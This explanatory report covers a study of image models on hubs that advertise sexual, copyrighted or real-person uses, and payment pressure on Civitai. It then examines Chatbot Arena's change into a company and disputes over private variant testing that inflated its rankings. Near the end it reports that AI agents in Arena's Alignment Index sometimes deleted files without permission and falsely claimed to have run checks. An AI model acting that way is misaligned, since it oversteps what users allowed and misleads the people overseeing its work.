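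*Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) studied a wider group of models. It searched eight hubs for image models that openly advertised a use that at least one major hub forbids or restricts, and found 23,947 by the end of May 2026, counting each version and each copy separately. About 76% offered sexual content and 38% copied protected characters or other intellectual property, and many had more than one such use. Only 935 advertised the likeness of a real person, and 1,105 advertised minors in sexual contexts.

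This definition is broad enough to include sexualised drawings of fictional adults, which are legal in many countries and which Civitai allows. But a keyword search misses models whose purpose is not openly stated, so the counts for the worst categories are probably too low.

Wang and colleagues report that the hubs themselves had copied or listed 40.76% of the models from somewhere else. A single archive site, which only lists models from other hubs, accounted for 8,318 of these 9,760 models. On the other seven hubs, about 9% of the models had been copied or listed this way.

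The study's figure of 11.99% for models still available after a ban refers to 997 of the 8,318 models on the archive site, all of which had come from Civitai and were no longer there. Those 997 models were about 4% of all the models in the study. The figure is not the share of all banned models that remain available, because the researchers did not start from a list of everything Civitai had removed.

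In April 2025, 62% of the models that appeared across all eight hubs were on the archive site. Nearly four-fifths of those arrived on April 24, the day after Civitai announced its new content rules. Wang and colleagues suggest that the rules influenced developers' choice of platform. But the archive copies listings from other hubs, so one large import by its operators or a few volunteers would produce the same spike.

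The April rules had almost no effect on new uploads to Civitai. Developers added 451 models of the kinds in the study that month and 446 in May. This is not very surprising, since most of the models were sexual in ways that Civitai still permitted.

Some of the trade takes place outside the hubs. Wang and colleagues traced 668 models, mostly pornographic or based on protected characters, to a single operation that made models to order, with a price list and a record of 914 completed commissions. A payment processor that cuts off a hub does not stop creators from selling through other services.

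### Payment companies, the law and the press

The order of events and Civitai's own explanations suggest that payment companies were the main cause of the 2025 bans. Civitai had a reason to blame someone else for an unpopular decision. But it did lose its card payments and more than half of its paying customers, and it announced the ban on models of real people the day the payments stopped. It had tolerated these models for more than two years, and it is hard to see why else it would have removed them all that week.

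New laws may partly explain the timing. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* notes that Civitai also cited new rules in the United States and Europe, and Wagner and Cetinic observe that it presented the ban mainly as legal compliance, not as an ethical decision. The American law was probably the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025, three days before the announcement. The act criminalizes publishing intimate images of real people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms a year to set up a system for removing them on request.

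That law did not require Civitai to delete a model that produces ordinary portraits, let alone within a week. But it may have affected Civitai partly by making payment companies more nervous about the site.

Journalism had its clearest effect in December 2023, when Civitai added safeguards on the day of publication and OctoML left within days. 404 Media has an interest in listing its own reporting among the causes of the 2025 ban, but it had documented the abuse for almost two years and given suppliers good reason to worry about being associated with the site. Reporting had the most effect when a company that Civitai depended on was willing to act. On its own, it did not persuade Civitai to drop bounties for real people in 2023.

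Civitai's ban on bounties for real people fits this account less well, because it came in August 2024, five months before the ultimatum the company describes. Payment companies may already have been complaining in private, or Civitai may have made the decision itself. It enforced the ban poorly, and did not delete the models until the loss of payments forced it to.

### The objection that payment companies also suppress lawful content

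Critics object that payment companies also use this power against people who harm nobody. In 2025 card companies also put pressure on Itch.io, a site where independent developers sell video games. 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* distinguishes lawful work like these games from the Civitai models, which people had used to make sexual images of real women without their consent.

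Sex workers have faced this pressure for much longer. In a survey by the Free Speech Coalition, an adult-industry trade group, nearly a quarter of adult workers and businesses reported that the payment company Stripe had banned them. A spokesman for the group told 404 Media that it was "a slap in the face" for Stripe to ban sex workers while profiting from AI platforms that exploited their images. The American Civil Liberties Union has asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Mastercard for discrimination against lawful adult businesses.

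Civitai's bans support part of this objection. In April 2025 the company banned pictures of invented adults with unusual fetishes but only hid and demonetised models of real women, and deleted them a month later. If Civitai's account of the January ultimatum is accurate, the processors had asked it to remove all sexual content, not just content made without consent. A rule based on harm to victims would have dealt with models of real people first and could have left most of the fictional material alone.

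The objection is a weaker argument against the May ban. The site's own rules had failed to protect the women these models depicted, who, like the victims of DeepNude, had no leverage as customers. The payment companies got the site to act when those women could not. But the companies act in their own commercial interests and might drop a lawful site just as abruptly. A Civitai user whose model is removed can appeal through a form on the site, whereas Civitai spent nine months asking one processor after another to take it back.

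## Chatbot Arena: a university evaluation project that became a company

Payment companies could force Civitai to change its rules because it couldn't earn money without them. An organisation that tests AI models has a similar weakness if it needs money from the companies that make them. Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers compare the answers of AI models, began in 2023 as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. It is now a company called Arena, which investors valued at $3.1 billion in October 2026. Its customers include developers of the models it ranks.

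Independence is a safety practice for evaluators because other people act on their results. A business may buy a model, or a developer may release one, because it scored well. If the evaluator has a reason to please the developer, it may give a good score to a model with faults that the test should have revealed. Credit-rating agencies have a similar conflict of interest, since the companies whose debt they rate usually pay for the ratings.

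Chatbot Arena originally measured which answers people preferred. Because people can prefer a false or dangerous answer, a high rank never proved that a model was safe. But developers cared a great deal about the ranking, so its history shows how an evaluator treats companies whose cooperation it needs.

### How votes become a ranking

A visitor types a question and receives answers from two models, labelled only A and B. The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, B, a tie or "both are bad". *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that the site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote, so a model's reputation cannot influence the result.

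Counting each model's wins would be unfair, because a model that mostly met weak opponents would look strong. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method that is also used for sports rankings. It gives each AI model i a positive strength π and assumes that

P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

A program then finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. If models A, B and C have strengths of 9, 3 and 1, A should beat B in 75% of votes, and B should beat C equally often. A should beat C in 90%, even if no vote has compared them directly. Arena converts the strengths to a scale like that of chess ratings, where a model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time.

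*Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), the founding paper, drew on more than 240,000 votes and found that volunteers' choices agreed well with expert raters'. The method still depends on which models the site shows, how often it shows them and which scores it publishes.

### From Berkeley to a $3.1 billion company

The project first belonged to LMSYS, a research collective that also built Vicuna, one of the language models in the early rankings. LMSYS therefore had a small stake in the results even while the project was academic. In September 2024 the project moved to its own website to gain "more independence", according to LMSYS's *Announcing a New Site for Chatbot Arena* (2024).

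In April 2025 two Berkeley researchers, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, and their adviser, Ion Stoica, turned Chatbot Arena into a company called LMArena. Maginative's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company* reported that the site had a million visitors a month. LMArena said the company would provide the resources to improve the site, and promised that it would stay "neutral, open, and accessible to everyone". It shortened its name to Arena in January 2026.

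| Funding round | Raised | Valuation | Annualised revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | $100 million | $600 million | No paid product yet |
| January 2026 | $150 million | $1.7 billion | $30 million |
| October 2026 | $200 million | $3.1 billion | Over $100 million |

*LMArena lands $1.7B valuation four months after launching its product* (Bort, 2026) reports the first valuation. The university's investment arm was one of the two lead investors in the January round, according to Cooley's *LMArena Secures $150 Million Series A* (2026), so the university now has a financial interest in its former research project. Lightspeed Venture Partners and Khosla Ventures led the latest round, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena ranks image generators as well as chatbots, and Lightspeed is also an investor in Stability AI, which makes image generators.

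Arena's revenue comes from AI Evaluations, a service it introduced in September 2025 to sell AI developers and other businesses detailed analysis of how models perform with Arena's users. Constantin (2026), in *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses*, notes that customers pay based on usage. The annualised revenue figure projects recent sales over a full year, so it could fall quickly if a few large customers bought less. This could give those customers leverage over Arena, although no public evidence shows that any has used it to improve a model's rank.

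### Private tests and selective publication

The most detailed criticism of the ranking appeared in the same month that the company was announced. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) combined records of two million votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models Arena ranks. They disclosed this and said they began asking questions after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its competitors.

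Developers could enter unreleased models under code names. In 2025, for example, Google tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Image as "Nano Banana". Developers could also test several private variants at once, release one and leave the others' scores unpublished. From January to March 2025, Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 comparisons and traced the anonymous entries. They counted 27 private variants from Meta, all shortly before it released Llama 4. They also counted ten from Google and none from university laboratories.

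Singh and colleagues accept that private testing can be useful, but object to letting developers choose which scores to publish. Every score is partly luck, because it depends on who happened to vote and what they asked.

Suppose a developer tests ten equally good variants. Each has a true score of 1,200, and the measured scores vary around it with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, each variant has about a 7% chance of scoring 1,215 or more. The chance that at least one of the ten does so is 1 − 0.933¹⁰, or about 50%. On average, the highest of ten such scores is 1.54 standard deviations above the true value:

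expected best score = 1,200 + 1.54 × 10 ≈ 1,215

When the developer publishes that score, its model looks about 15 points better than it is, even though every vote was honest. A competitor that enters only one variant gets a score that is right on average. With 27 variants, the expected error rises to about 20 points.

A 15-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, which few users would notice, but it can move a model several places. Singh and colleagues submitted the same Cohere model twice, and the copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* replied that the two scores' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a developer who can choose the better score benefits from the noise. The margins were about 20 points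 either way, which suggests a standard deviation of about 10 if they are the usual 95% margins.

The two sides disagreed more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that also differed in quality and found that testing 20 of them raised the best score by about 50 points. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary of the same section, which gives a gain of about 100 points for only ten variants. Arena objected that the simulation behind the 100-point claim used an arbitrary spread of scores, and calculated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

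Arena also argued that new votes soon remove the error, and the arithmetic supports this. In the example, the chosen variant's expected error halves to about 8 points once it has received as many new votes as it had in testing, and falls to 1.5 points once it has received nine times as many. But Arena used to add a model to the public ranking once it had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. A new model's first public score, the one most useful for publicity, could therefore be based entirely on the votes the developer had used to choose it.

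Arena's best argument is that the variants usually differ, so testing helps developers find and release a better model. This is a real benefit if Arena's voters have the same preferences as other users. If they don't, developers may choose models that suit the site but are no better elsewhere. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on evaluators that hide part of their method, also warns that models may fit the kinds of questions popular on Arena too closely.

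### Who gets the volunteers' data

Developers can also use the site to learn what people ask and which answers they like. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. A developer that runs its own model can collect every question sent to that model, while one that relies on another company's service has to use public data or request 20% of the data involving its model.

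Arena replied that open models made up 40.9% of the total, and that the paper's first version had left out open-weight models such as Llama. The later version lists fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Together with open-weight models, they make up 38.6%, so the two sides now roughly agree on the number, but not on whether it is fair.

Part of the difference came from how often the site showed each model. On some days a single model from OpenAI or Google appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while the highest share for Reka, a small developer, was 3.3%. Arena said it showed the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. That makes sense for a website that wants people to return, but extra votes are most useful for models whose scores are still uncertain. In 2024 the organisers had themselves proposed choosing models on that basis.

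Arena had also almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, although its official list of retired models had only 47. Removing models can distort the scores of those that remain, because the questions change over time. The share of questions in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, and strength in those languages could not raise the score of a model that had already been removed. Singh and colleagues simulated four models on a changing mix of two tasks, and removing one model halfway through completely changed the final order of the four.

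To find out how much the Arena data might help a developer, the researchers trained three versions of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, varying only the share of training material that came from Arena. They tested each version on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 difficult questions from the site, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge its answers against those of a small Llama model.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against Llama on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
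|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The rise from 23.5% to 49.9% is the 112% improvement that the paper reports. The flat MMLU results suggest that the models had mostly learned to answer the kind of question asked on Arena. Repeated questions would help with this, since 7.3% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

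Arena objected that ArenaHard has no human voters, so the experiment did not show a 112% gain on the site. ArenaHard's results usually match the public ranking closely, but that may not hold for models trained on data from the same source as the benchmark. Later work by Arena gives stronger evidence that training on voting data can raise a model's public rank. In October 2026 Arena reported that it had trained image generators on five million of its own votes and moved one of them, FLUX.2-dev, to second place on its public ranking. Few developers have that many votes to train on.

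### Llama 4 and the new rules

The organisers had promised new rules before the paper came out, because of a dispute over Llama 4. In early April 2025, Meta's Maverick model reached second place, which surprised users because they did not find it that good. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* describes the ranked version, which differed from the model Meta had released, as "optimized for conversationality".

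In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customised to appeal to voters. They added the public version to the ranking and promised to update their policies so that evaluations would be "fair, reproducible".

After the paper, Chatbot Arena's operators made more specific plans to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants before release, and to mark models they had retired. If a developer tested more than ten variants in parallel, its score would be labelled "provisional" until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. A developer that tested exactly ten would avoid the label, even though ten equally good variants are enough to produce the 15-point error in the example.

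Singh and colleagues proposed that Arena permanently publish every private score and limit each developer to a small number of variants, such as three at a time. The organisers planned neither change. They said that their policy had always been to publish results only for publicly available models, and that their rules on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. They denied favouring large companies, and said they had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in early 2025, more than OpenAI or xAI.

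### Whether the problems began before the company

All the main problems in the paper predate the company's first outside investment. In November 2024, Cohere's researchers complained about how often their model appeared and learned that some developers were testing several private variants. The following month, the organisers publicly committed to showing models at a consistent rate, but the researchers continued to find large differences in how often models appeared. Meta tested its 27 variants in March 2025, the month before the organisers announced the company.

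Arena's investors and paying customers therefore cannot have caused the original problems, unless the founders were already making allowances for a business they planned to start. Commercial pressure could still have come from the developers, because a high rank was valuable advertising for them and the organisers needed their newest models to keep the site interesting. Singh and colleagues suggest that the problems may have built up gradually, through design choices and concessions to large developers. They also note that adding so many models took the organisers a lot of work.

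Private testing was already common by then. In April 2025 Arena counted more than 300 tests of unreleased models, compared with just over 400 public models. Forming a company gave the organisers money to manage this work better, but it added a conflict of interest, because some of the developers they had to supervise could now become their customers.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) still cautions that a model's rank may partly reflect adaptation to Arena rather than general ability.

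### What stayed open

Before the company raised money, the organisers described their platform and analysis tools as open source and said they had released millions of conversations. The company has kept some of this openness. It published Arena-Rank, the software that calculates its rankings, in December 2025 and the full history of its public rankings in April 2026. It also reports margins of error and has funded independent academic research on evaluation since February 2026. Individuals can still use the site for free.

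These releases help outsiders check the calculation, but most of the 2025 dispute was about earlier steps, such as which models the site showed and which private scores stayed unpublished. A history of public rankings doesn't show variants that were never listed. Arena's research announcements from November 2025 to November 2026 include no new collection of conversations or individual votes, although it may have released some without a separate announcement. Arena now sells its most detailed analysis to customers.

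The company has added evaluations that are more closely related to safety than the original vote was. In July 2026 it introduced a ranking that accounts for factual accuracy as well as preference. On October 8, the day it announced its latest funding, it published the Arena Alignment Index, which compares 27 models using 90,000 sessions in which people gave AI agents real work.

The index tracks whether agents do things nobody requested, attribute statements or facts to the wrong source, or falsely report that they have finished a task. Arena found that newer models did better, but even leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they had not run. Because the sessions come from ordinary use, a model is less likely to treat them as a test and behave unusually well. However, they mainly show how models behave when people want help with tasks such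 as programming and research, and provide little evidence of how a model would respond to someone planning an attack.

A group of students working in their spare time probably could not have paid for such a project. The funding announcement, quoted in IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), says the world needs a neutral third party to check whether AI is safe in actual use, and presents Arena as that party. Several OpenAI models were near the top of the preliminary index, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came sixth and Claude Fable ninth. Arena now publishes safety rankings of AI developers, which are also among the main buyers of its paid service.
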